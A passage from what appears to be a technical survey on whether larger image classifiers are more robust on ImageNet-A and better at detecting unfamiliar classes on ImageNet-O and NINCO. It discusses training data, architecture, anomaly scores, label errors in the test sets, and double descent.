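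### Confidence and texture

Orhan also measured calibration error and the area under the response rate accuracy curve (AURRA) on ImageNet-A. The last column gives shape bias, explained below.

| Channels per group | Training data | Calibration error (%) | AURRA (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ImageNet-1K | 54.5 | 12.3 | 25.9 |
| 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 26.8 | 66.3 | 39.1 |
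| 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 22.8 | 75.0 | 42.7 |
| 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 19.0 | 80.2 | 40.6 |
| 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 17.6 | 82.4 | 42.8 |

Calibration error fell by 36.9 points over the whole series, while accuracy rose by 50.8 points. Higher accuracy by itself reduces overconfidence, so the lower calibration error does not prove that the networks' confidence became a better indicator of whether their answers were correct.

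AURRA gives better evidence, because we can compare each score with the accuracy $a$, which uninformative confidence would give, and with the highest score possible at that accuracy. If a network were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, its accuracy would be 100% until it had used up its right answers and would then fall, which gives

$$\text{AURRA}_{\max} = a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{r}\,dr = a(1-\ln a)$$

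where $r$ is the share of pictures answered. For the ImageNet-trained network, the possible range is from 10.2% to 33.5%, and its score of 12.3% is only 9% of the way up. The Instagram-trained network of the same size is 58% of the way up its own range, and the widest network is 71% of the way up. Both data and width therefore improved the ranking of right and wrong answers, and data again did most of it.

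The networks still depended heavily on texture. Orhan tested them on 1,201 artificial pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either shape or texture. Training on the Instagram pictures raised it from 25.9% to 39.1%. Making the network six times wider raised it only to 42.8%, while people score 95.9%.

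But shape bias doesn't predict accuracy on ImageNet-A well. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted with artistic textures has a shape bias of 81%, almost twice that of the widest Instagram-trained network. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of training on ImageNet-A, accuracy was only 2.30%. Networks can evidently learn to recognise many of these photographs while relying mostly on texture, and a preference for shape doesn't help much by itself.

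Wider networks weren't reliably more robust to perturbations computed to fool them either. After a ten-step attack, the four Instagram-trained networks had accuracies between 29.7% and 40.7%, and the widest had the lowest. After 50 steps, all four were at 0.3% or below. Orhan concludes that these networks have no genuine robustness to such attacks, despite their much higher scores on natural adversarial examples.

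### Pictures without human labels

Xie and colleagues got an even higher score from extra pictures with no human labels at all. Their method, Noisy Student, has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the labelled ImageNet-1K pictures.
2. Have the teacher label a large collection of other pictures, by giving each one a probability for every class.
3. Train a second network, the student, on both sets of pictures. The student is at least as large as the teacher, and its training includes noise, such as distorted pictures and randomly disabled parts of the network.
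4. Use the student as the next teacher and repeat.

The extra pictures came from JFT. Xie and colleagues ignored its labels, kept pictures that a small EfficientNet classified with more than 30% confidence, and balanced the classes. This left 81 million different pictures, some of which they repeated to reach a total of 130 million. The final student was EfficientNet-L2, which is deeper and wider than EfficientNet-B7 and has 480 million parameters, compared with 66 million in B7.

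EfficientNet-L2 scored 49.6% on ImageNet-A when trained without the extra pictures and 83.7% when trained with Noisy Student. Its five highest-rated classes included the correct one for 95.2% of the photographs, up from 78.6%.

The nearest comparison for the effect of size is EfficientNet-B7, for which Li and colleagues measured 38.09%. By that comparison, going from B7 to L2 would have added about 11.5 points (0.47 in log-odds), and Noisy Student another 34.1 points (1.65 in log-odds). This split is close to the one in the Instagram series but less reliable, because the two EfficientNets come from different studies and differ in training recipe and input resolution as well as size.

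Xie and colleagues split the improvement over B7 on ordinary ImageNet in the same way, attributing 0.5 points to the larger network and 2.9 to Noisy Student.

The extra data also doesn't account for the whole Noisy Student gain. In a test with EfficientNet-B5, the method and 130 million extra pictures raised ordinary accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%. When Xie and colleagues removed the noise from the student's training on those pictures, accuracy reached only 84.3%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the noise, which trains the student to give the same answer for a distorted picture as the teacher gave for a clean one. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat this test on ImageNet-A, so the share of the gain due to noise there is unknown.

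### Whether size pays only when data grows

Large networks have more parameters to fit, so they might need more data to benefit from their size. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) supports this idea. It pre-trained enlarged ResNets of five sizes on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M, then tested them on other classification tasks. The largest networks gained little from their size when pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, the smallest dataset. More data barely helped the smallest network, and on some tasks that network did worse after pre-training on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-21K. Testing it alone could wrongly suggest that more data is useless.

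Noisy Student is a partial counterexample. In a version without repeated rounds of training, Xie and colleagues used each EfficientNet from B0 to B7 as both teacher and student, and the extra pictures raised ordinary accuracy by about 0.8 points at every size. How much a small network benefits from extra data may therefore depend on how it is trained.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied both network size and the amount of pre-training data. They compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide. They pre-trained both on subsets of ImageNet-21K ranging from 1.28 million to 13 million images, with five lengths of training for each subset, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. They tested the networks under distribution shift, using datasets including ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet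 and video frames.

For the larger network, more data and longer training together cut errors on shifted images by about 20% to 30%. The larger network made 5% to 20% fewer errors than the smaller one, and its advantage generally grew with more data and longer training. On the smaller subsets, training for too long sometimes increased errors, probably through overfitting. These results fit the pattern in *BiT*, but the larger network differs in both depth and width, so their effects can't be separated.

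The growing advantage may partly reflect the choice of measure, because the relative reduction in errors can grow even when the improvement in odds is constant. Suppose a larger network's odds of a correct answer are always 1.5 times a smaller network's. If the smaller network's accuracy is 40%, the larger one's is 50%, and errors fall by 17%. If extra data lifts the smaller network to 60%, the larger one reaches 69%, and errors fall by 23%.

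The ResNeXt results on ImageNet-A depend a lot on the measure used. The next table compares the effect of doubling the width of ResNeXts trained on ImageNet-1K alone, using scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, with the effect for ResNeXts first trained on Instagram images.

| Change in channels per group | Training data | Accuracy gained (points) | Errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
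| 4 to 8 | ImageNet-1K | 4.35 | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| 8 to 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 7.7 | 14% | 1.4 |

Width helped more with the larger training set when measured by percentage points of accuracy gained or errors removed, but less when measured by the change in the odds of a correct answer. The odds measure makes small gains look large when accuracy is near zero. The second doubling also started from a wider network, so diminishing returns may have reduced its effect. We can't tell from these two comparisons whether width and data reinforce each other on ImageNet-A.

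They do show that width can help without extra data. EfficientNet-L2 shows more clearly that a large network can do well on ImageNet-A without far more training data. It was trained only on ImageNet-1K and scored 49.6%, more than the 45.4% of the narrowest ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its training recipe, architecture and higher input resolution probably contributed too, so the score doesn't reflect size alone.

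Djolonga and colleagues also tested which abilities improve with network size and training data. They cut 614 objects out of photographs, pasted them onto 867 plain nature backgrounds, and varied each object's size, position and rotation. With more training data, accuracy depended less on all three, and the effect was stronger in the larger network. Across object sizes, accuracy improved most for objects covering 10% to 20% of the picture. Objects in ImageNet-A are often small, so this plausibly explains part of the gain there. It can't explain all of it, because many objects in ImageNet-A were still hard to recognise after being enlarged.

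### Architecture at the same scale

Networks of similar size and with similar training data can still score very differently on ImageNet-A. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared BiT networks with ViT, the original vision transformer, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. On ordinary ImageNet, the large transformer ViT-L/16 scored 85.15% and BiT's ResNet-101x3 scored 84.7%. On ImageNet-A, the transformer scored 28.10%, 4.3 times the BiT network's score, even though the transformer has fewer parameters (305 million against 388 million).

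The ratio implies that the BiT network scored about 6.5%. The pre-trained ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment scored 11.41% with one fifteenth as many parameters. A difference in scoring or image preparation more likely explains this gap than harm from extra size. Djolonga and colleagues found that changing the image preparation considerably improved BiT's results on ImageNet-A. The absolute scores in the two studies therefore shouldn't be combined into one trend with size. Even the ratio may partly reflect image preparation that suited one design better, as well as differences in training method.

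Paul and Chen also tested how much networks rely on backgrounds by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. With backgrounds from a random class, the BiT network scored 76.6% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 78.9%. The BiT network lost less accuracy than the ResNet-50 when random backgrounds replaced matching ones (4.6 points against 7.3), but it was less accurate on matching backgrounds to begin with. These results give no sign that greater size and more data made it better overall at recognising objects in unusual surroundings.

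Within one family of transformers, a model with more parameters can also be less accurate. ViT-L/32 has 307 million parameters and scores 80.99% on ordinary ImageNet, while ViT-B/16 has 87 million and scores 83.97%. The two need similar amounts of computing. ViT-L/32 cuts each picture into patches 32 pixels across, and its extra parameters don't make up for the detail that ViT-B/16 preserves by using 16-pixel patches.

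### Whether the networks had seen the test photographs

Models trained on huge collections may score well partly because the collections contain the test photographs. ImageNet-A's photographs were on public websites before anyone assembled the set, and people often post the same photograph in several places. Xie and colleagues removed ImageNet's validation images from JFT, which protects their ordinary accuracy score but not their ImageNet-A score, because ImageNet-A's photographs come from elsewhere. Orhan reports no search for duplicates in the Instagram collection, which Facebook hasn't released.

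The Instagram pictures raised the ResNeXt's accuracy by 35.2 points, or 2,640 of the 7,500 test photographs. Duplicates could explain the whole gain only if at least that many test photographs were in the Instagram collection, with tags accurate enough to teach the right class, and the network remembered each one among a billion others. That seems unlikely because the test photographs came largely from iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine, although nobody has ruled out a smaller contribution from duplicates.

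Noisy Student gives better evidence, because its training used no human labels for the extra pictures, so the teacher had to label any ImageNet-A photographs in JFT. The first teacher was an EfficientNet-B7, and a network of that design gets about 62% of ImageNet-A wrong. In the first round, the teacher would therefore have mislabelled most duplicates or labelled them with too little confidence to pass the filter. Training on them would mostly have taught the student the teacher's mistakes, so the gain of 34.1 points is hard to explain by memorised answers.

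Overlap could also distort comparisons between networks of different sizes, because larger networks can memorise more. All four ResNeXts were trained on the same Instagram pictures, including any duplicates, but a wider one might have memorised more of those duplicates.

Training on photographs similar to the test images is different from training on the test images themselves. A large collection will contain many more photographs of small dragonflies, cluttered rooms and odd viewpoints than ImageNet-1K does, and a network that learns from them gains a useful ability. However, this is better described as the network becoming familiar with such pictures than as it learning to handle unfamiliar ones.

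Training on a small number of similar photographs isn't enough. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 photographs per class, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy stayed below 2%, and the correct class was among its top five predictions less than 5% of the time. The photographs seem to be difficult in too many different ways for a few thousand examples to cover. However, the test used only one small network, which has the same design as the networks used to select the photographs.

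### How much room is left

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-A in a comparison of more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP while it classifies new pictures. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class and choosing the closest match, so it can name ImageNet classes without training on ImageNet labels. Without adjustment, the ViT-B/16 version scored 47.87% on ImageNet-A and 66.72% on ordinary ImageNet.

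A plain ResNet-50 is almost ten points more accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet but scores 2.17% on ImageNet-A, so CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-A can't come from higher ordinary accuracy. It may come from more varied training pictures, learning with captions, the transformer design, or not sharing the errors of the ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A's photographs.

Size still makes a large difference among models of this type. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 that Taesiri and colleagues tested scored 71.28% on ImageNet-A, over 23 points more than ViT-B/16. OpenAI trained both models on the same captioned images, but ViT-L/14 also uses slightly smaller patches, and the two scores come from different studies.

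Some of the gap can be closed without a larger model. The best method that Huang and colleagues tested raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A to 58.44% by slightly adjusting the numbers that represent each class name. A simpler method, which leaves the model unchanged and takes a vote among its confident predictions on many altered versions of each picture, reached 56.08%. As in the zooming experiments on ResNets, part of the difficulty of ImageNet-A comes from how the picture is presented to the model.

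ImageNet-A is still hard for small models, but the strongest models have been close to its ceiling since Noisy Student reached 83.7%, misclassifying about 1,220 of the 7,500 photographs. People score about 90%, which would mean roughly 750 errors. Once models reach that level, the differences between them will depend increasingly on doubtful labels and on pictures that people also find hard, which makes ImageNet-A a poor test of whether making models even larger still helps.

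## Studies of size and the detection of unfamiliar classes

The strongest models now classify most of ImageNet-A correctly, but scores on ImageNet-O have stayed low. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, no network trained only on ImageNet-1K had an AUPR above 25%, and random scoring gives 16.7%. Larger networks scored slightly higher in every family. Size may do little to help a network detect unfamiliar classes. But the results could also be low because of the anomaly score, the use of AUPR, or the photographs themselves, in which case larger networks may be better at this task than their scores suggest.

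### Softmax confidence and its alternatives

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw outputs $z_k$, so adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. With three classes, outputs of 12, 8 and 7 give the first class a confidence of 97.6%, and so do outputs of 5, 1 and 0, even though the evidence for that class seems much weaker in the second case.

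A classifier can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar object if the object resembles one class more than it resembles the other 999. ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops, and ImageNet-O contains pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which look more like a triceratops than like most of the other classes. A class that leads all the others by 7 in raw output gets a confidence of 52%, and a lead of 10 raises that to 96%. Training doesn't discourage large leads on such pictures, because every training image belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, and a larger lead for the right class always lowers the training loss.

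Softmax can also make familiar pictures look unfamiliar. Basart points out that many ImageNet classes look alike, so a classifier often spreads its confidence over several of them. Suppose two breeds of dog each have an output of 10 and the other 998 classes have outputs of 0. Each breed then gets about 49% confidence, and an ordinary photograph of a dog looks fairly anomalous. The maximum logit, the largest $z_k$ before softmax, avoids this because it stays at 10 however many similar classes there are. Basart found that it outperformed earlier methods in three large-scale settings.

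Hendrycks and colleagues tested the maximum logit and two methods that need extra training on ImageNet-O, and found that they made almost no difference. One of the trained methods adds a branch that estimates the network's confidence. The other also trains the network to predict how far a picture has been rotated, which had helped with unfamiliar classes in earlier work.

| Alternative method | Network | AUPR with softmax confidence (%) | AUPR with the alternative (%) |
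|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | DenseNet-121 | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Maximum logit | ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Confidence branch | ResNet-50 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Rotation prediction | ResNet-50 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

Across more than ten networks, the maximum logit was slightly worse than softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar classes. This may be partly because the filter favoured images with high softmax confidence, which will often have a high maximum logit too. The result for the confidence branch is also hard to interpret, because the network with the branch may have been a worse network overall. It scored only 0.35% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for the plain ResNet-50.

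A method called ODIN did much better in a later study, but under more favorable conditions. ODIN divides the raw outputs by a large number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. It also alters each picture slightly to increase the network's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues had decided against ODIN because researchers have to tune its settings on unfamiliar pictures.

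Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tried two temperatures and several sizes of alteration on a range of networks. ResNet-152 had the best AUROC, at 82.18%, and the older VGG-16 had the best AUPR, at 60.25%. ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) had the lowest false positive rate, but it still flagged 76.93% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

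These figures are optimistic, since Srivastava and colleagues chose the settings using ImageNet-O itself, but they suggest that the networks' outputs contain information about unfamiliar classes that the usual score does not capture. The ranking of networks also depends on the score. With softmax confidence, DPN-98 had the best AUROC and AUPR. With ODIN, a different network came first on each of the three measures, and the best on AUPR had only 16 layers.

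### AUPR near chance

AUPR changes very little among poor detectors. The worst possible detector would rank all 10,000 familiar images as more anomalous than any of the 2,000 unfamiliar ones. When it finally reached the $k$-th unfamiliar image, its precision would be $k/(10{,}000+k)$. Averaging this over all 2,000 gives

$$1 - 5\ln(1.2) \approx 8.8\%$$

AUPR therefore rises by about 8 points from a fully reversed ranking to a random one, and by 83 points from a random ranking to a perfect one. AUROC rises by 50 points in each case.

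A simple model shows what this compression does to the comparison of networks. Suppose the anomaly scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal curves with the same spread, and the unfamiliar curve lies $d$ standard deviations higher. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUPR} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{\varphi(s)}{1+5\,\frac{Q(s+d)}{Q(s)}}\,ds$$

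where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point and $Q$ is the area to the right. The 5 is the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images. Working out the integral gives these pairs:

| AUROC (%) | AUPR with ImageNet-O's proportions (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 22.6 |
| 70 | 32.6 |
| 80 | 48.2 |
| 90 | 70.1 |
| 100 | 100 |

Raising AUROC from 50% to 60% adds 6 points of AUPR, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 22. Every network in the original comparison has an AUROC in the range where AUPR changes least.

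Under this model, ResNet-50's AUPR of 16.2% corresponds to an AUROC of about 49%, and ResNet-152's 18.0% to about 53%. This gain of 3.9 points equals the gain in accuracy on ImageNet-A. ResNet-152's AUROC is 5.6% of the way from chance to perfect detection, while its AUPR is 1.6% of the way. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A is also 5.6% of the way from chance to perfect. Res2Net-152 would have an AUROC of about 62% on ImageNet-O, which is 23% of the way from chance to perfect detection, compared with 22% for its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

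This calculation is only illustrative, because real confidence scores don't follow normal curves and the filtering has probably bunched the unfamiliar images at high confidence. Srivastava and colleagues measured AUROC on ImageNet-O with softmax confidence, but they show the results for individual networks only in a chart, so there are no exact published figures to check the model against. Still, the calculation casts doubt on the claim that size helps less with unfamiliar classes, because much or all of the difference between the two sets could come from measuring one with AUPR and the other with accuracy. The low scores themselves are not an artefact of AUPR, since an AUROC of 53% is barely better than guessing.

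### Familiar objects among the unfamiliar ones

Some ImageNet-O photographs show objects from ImageNet-1K classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each commonly used test set. Leaving out unclear cases, they found such objects in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 16% and 24%, or roughly 320 to 480 of the 2,000 photographs.

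Other test sets had a larger share of images containing familiar objects. The share was 59.5% for Places, a set of scene photographs, and below 5% for only two sets. It was between 20% and 53% for test sets drawn from the larger ImageNet collection, partly because that collection's classes overlap with those of ImageNet-1K. For example, the larger collection has a class for pickles, and ImageNet-1K has one for cucumbers. Other images contain a familiar object by accident, often in the background.

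Some pictures meant to test unfamiliar classes also contain familiar objects, which tends to lower the scores of better networks. One such picture shows a flying fox, an unfamiliar class, in front of some oranges, a familiar one. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and answered confidently, which the test counted as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the test counted the picture as correctly rejected.

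If a fifth of ImageNet-O's 2,000 photographs actually showed familiar classes, a perfect detector would rank the other 1,600 first and scatter these 400 among the familiar images, giving an AUPR of about 87% and an AUROC of 90%. This lower maximum hardly matters for networks whose AUPR is between 15% and 25%.

Mislabelled images could matter more for comparisons between networks. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so the overall change is four fifths of the change on truly unfamiliar images plus one fifth of the change on mislabelled ones. If ResNet-152 recognised more of the mislabelled images and so lost 5 points on them, its estimated overall gain of 3.9 points would mean a gain of 6.1 points on the rest. Mislabelling could therefore make size look noticeably less useful than it is, but it can't explain why the scores are so close to chance, since most of the photographs are correctly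 labelled.

*In or Out?* measured the effect of images with familiar objects in four other test sets, using one vision transformer. Removing these images cut the number of missed anomalies by more than half in some cases. On Species, a set of animal, plant and fungus photographs, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images that did contain a familiar object. The better of two detectors also improved more when these images were removed. Its error rate on Species fell by 33.2 points, compared with 25.6 points for softmax confidence.

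Researchers have since built cleaner test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO, which has 5,879 photographs in 64 unfamiliar classes, and checked every image. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a larger set, which has 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

### Larger and smaller networks on NINCO

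NINCO allows a test of size without ImageNet-O's filtering and with far fewer labelling errors. *In or Out?* reports AUROC on NINCO for 26 networks with eleven anomaly scores. Two pairs of convolutional networks differ mainly in size. EfficientNet-B0 and B7 were trained only on ImageNet-1K. ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Base, which use a more recent convolutional design, were both pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

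The table below compares them on five scores. The last three use the network's features, the numbers that its final layer turns into class outputs. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those typical of the nearest class, relative to their distance from those of the training set as a whole. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the features with that of each class. ViM combines the class outputs with a measure of how much of the features falls outside the patterns common in the training set.

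| Anomaly score | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B7 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.8 | 79.6 | 85.1 | 87.9 |
| Maximum logit | 78.5 | 72.8 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 85.0 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| ViM | 81.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

The larger network, EfficientNet-B7, is 7.2 points more accurate than the smaller one on ordinary ImageNet, but it is slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar classes with softmax confidence and much worse with the maximum logit. With relative Mahalanobis distance, it is 5.9 points better. Its features seem to separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than the smaller network's do, but its final class outputs lose that advantage. EfficientNet-B7 also takes larger input images, so its better features may not be due to size alone.

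ConvNeXt-Base outperforms ConvNeXt-Tiny on four of the five scores. The two tie on the fifth, ViM, which is the best score for each network and gives both an AUROC of 92.5%. Switching from softmax confidence to ViM on ConvNeXt-Tiny therefore improves detection more than moving to ConvNeXt-Base and keeping softmax confidence.

A third pair is the base and large versions of CLIP, used without any ImageNet training. With a score suited to CLIP, the large version had an AUROC of 81.1% on NINCO and the base version had 74.9%. This is the largest advantage for size with a standard score, but the large version also takes higher-resolution images.

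Scores that use features have their own weaknesses. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also tested the detectors on artificial images that any detector should reject, such as plain black or white rectangles. ViM and the two versions of Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A ConvNeXt-Base trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted every black image as familiar when scored with Mahalanobis distance, but none when scored with softmax confidence. A score that shows a larger network doing better on photographs can therefore be unsafe when a camera fails.

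Many of the remaining errors on NINCO involve close relatives of familiar classes. The best detector, a pre-trained vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, accepted as familiar 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they often confuse with bagels. A vision transformer trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the same seal pictures as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Such a network can evidently learn the difference when its training labels require it, but a network trained only on the 1,000 classes has no such labels to learn from, whatever its size.

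### Whether more accurate classifiers are better detectors

A common argument for size is that larger networks are more accurate on familiar classes, and that more accurate networks are better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Vaze and colleagues (2022) posed the second claim as a question in the title of their paper, asking whether a good classifier of familiar classes is enough to detect unfamiliar ones.

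The NINCO results support the second step when measured by false positive rate, but not by AUROC. To compute the false positive rate, *In or Out?* sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then counts the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, averaged over the 64 classes. With softmax confidence, this rate tends to fall as accuracy rises. Among the twelve networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, accuracy has a correlation of −0.80 with the false positive rate, but only 0.16 with AUROC.

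A ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy has an AUROC of 81.5%, higher than that of several networks with accuracies of 84% or more. But its false positive rate on unfamiliar images is 72.4%, while those networks have rates between 65% and 70%. The threshold for this rate depends on the least confident 5% of familiar images. A more accurate network probably ranks fewer familiar images near the bottom, so it can use a stricter threshold. That doesn't help with unfamiliar images that get very high confidence, which also lower the AUROC.

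The EfficientNets follow the same pattern. From B0 to B7, the false positive rate with softmax confidence falls from 72.0% to 66.8%, while AUROC gets slightly worse. Whether the larger model is better therefore depends on how the detector will be used. B7 is preferable if only a few familiar images can be wrongly rejected, but B0 is at least as good on average over all thresholds.

The relation between accuracy and the false positive rate also disappears when each network uses its best score. *In or Out?* found that the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K then performed about equally, with false positive rates between 54% and 64%. EfficientNet-B7 had the lowest rate, 53.7%, and B0 had a rate of 61.3%, but a ResNet-50 that is less accurate than most of these networks was close to B0, at 62.1%.

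Pre-training made a larger difference than size. Using softmax confidence, ConvNeXt-Base accepted 64.7% of unfamiliar images when trained only on ImageNet-1K and 47.2% after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. Among pre-trained models, going from the Tiny to the Base version lowered the rate by 7.5 points, less than half of that 17.5-point drop. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked whether overlap with ImageNet-21K explains such gains by comparing the NINCO classes that overlap with it with those that don't. They saw no clear difference in how much pre-training helped.

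Not all pre-training worked this well. One vision transformer, pre-trained as part of CLIP and then trained on ImageNet-1K, reached 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images. Its AUROC with softmax confidence was 78.8%, lower than that of EfficientNet-B0, which is 8.5 points less accurate. Noisy Student, the self-training method that brought large gains on ImageNet-A, also did little to improve detection. An EfficientNet-B7 trained with it accepted 55.7% of unfamiliar images with its best score, slightly more than the 53.7% for a B7 trained without it. A method can therefore greatly improve recognition of difficult photographs of familiar things without improving detection of unfamiliar ones.

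Earlier work was more favourable to large pre-trained transformers. *In or Out?* notes that Fort and colleagues (2021) and *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* found vision transformers exceptionally good at detecting unfamiliar classes. Its own results agree when the detector uses features. With Mahalanobis distance, a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K reached an AUROC of 95.0%, the highest in the comparison. With softmax confidence, the same model scored 87.2%, slightly below ConvNeXt-Base. Without the pre-training, a ViT-B of the same size and input resolution reached only 86.5% with Mahalanobis distance. The ViT-B's advantage therefore depended on both the pre-training and the detection score.

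Labelling errors may also have affected earlier studies of accuracy and detection. The audit for *In or Out?* found familiar objects in 41.6% of the images in the harder test set by Vaze and colleagues, and in 38.2% of those in the benchmark from *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection*. Such images lower the detection scores of networks that recognise more, so they would usually make the link between accuracy and detection look weaker. They could therefore hide a positive link, but are unlikely to explain one.

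*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests the link between accuracy and detection while keeping network size fixed. It compares 54 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Across all 54 networks, accuracy and detection were almost unrelated. Detection improved with accuracy among the less accurate networks, many of them adversarially trained, but worsened as other training methods raised accuracy above that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

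This result undermines the two-step argument. If a better training recipe can raise accuracy and make detection worse, higher accuracy isn't enough to predict that a larger network will be a better detector, so the larger network has to be tested on unfamiliar images. The study doesn't show that accuracy gained through size also makes detection worse, because all its networks have the same depth and width.

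Differences in training recipe also complicate comparisons between published networks of different sizes, since developers often use newer recipes for their larger models. A recipe that raises accuracy but worsens detection could cancel the benefit of size. This may partly explain why EfficientNet-B7 does no better than B0 with softmax confidence, although nobody has tested this by training both with the same recipe.

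### Networks just large enough to fit their data

Making a model larger may also help over one range of sizes and hurt over another. In classification, researchers have observed double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises near the point where the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether detection of unfamiliar inputs follows the same curve.

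In the theoretical part of *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar and colleagues studied a simple two-class classifier fitted by least squares to normally distributed data. They defined a risk that depends on the classifier's confidence on both training data and unfamiliar data. They report that this risk has an infinite peak when the number of parameters equals the number of training samples.

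The reason for such a peak is easiest to see in ordinary least squares. Suppose a model has $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples with independent normal inputs, and the labels contain some noise. If $p$ is larger than $n$, many settings fit the data perfectly, and we take the one with the smallest weights. The noise adds an error to the weights. Measured against the variance of the noise, the expected squared length of this error is

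$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ if } p > n+1$$

With 100 examples, this is about 1 for a model with 50 parameters, 10 for one with 90, 11 for one with 110, and 1 again for one with 200. Near the peak, the model has just enough parameters to fit every noisy label, and it can do so only with very large weights. Large weights produce extreme outputs on new inputs, including unfamiliar ones, and in a classifier, extreme outputs mean high confidence. A much larger model can fit the same labels with small weights.

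According to a summary of *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detection got worse as networks widened to near the point where they could just fit their training data, then recovered as width increased further. If so, a comparison of two widths could show that size helps or that it hurts, depending on where those widths fall relative to that point.

It is unclear where ImageNet networks fall on this curve. ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters and is trained on 1.28 million images, so comparing those two numbers would place it far beyond the peak. But each image has a target for each of 1,000 classes, or 1.28 billion targets in all, and by that count even the largest ResNeXt is well short of the peak. The theory covers only two classes and a linear model, so it doesn't show which count is right. In the ImageNet-O comparisons, AUPR rose at all ten steps up in size. However,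 most of those steps increased depth, and the networks were too far apart in size to reveal a narrow dip.

Tang, Hou and colleagues, in *Simplification Is All You Need against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, by contrast, attribute high confidence on unfamiliar inputs to excess complexity. They report that this confidence falls when they reduce a network's capacity through knowledge distillation, in which a smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Removing some of the network's ReLU operations, which replace negative values with zero, reduced overconfidence further.

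Lower confidence improves the detection of unfamiliar images only if confidence falls more on them than on familiar images. AUROC and AUPR depend only on how images rank by confidence, so if a network became less confident about every image by the same proportion, it would be less overconfident but its AUROC and AUPR would not change.

Distillation changes a network's training targets as well as its size. The smaller network learns from probabilities spread over several classes, whereas ordinary labels assign all the probability to one. A comparison in *In or Out?* suggests that this can improve detection by itself. The developers of XCiT-M, a vision transformer, released two versions of the same size, one trained normally and the other with distillation. Using softmax confidence, the distilled version had an AUROC of 82.7%, compared with 77.9% for the other. Some of the improvement that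 Tang and colleagues attribute to lower capacity may therefore come from distillation. Separating the two effects would require distilling the same teacher into networks of several sizes and comparing how well each detects unfamiliar classes.

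## Tests of size on other distribution shifts, and theory

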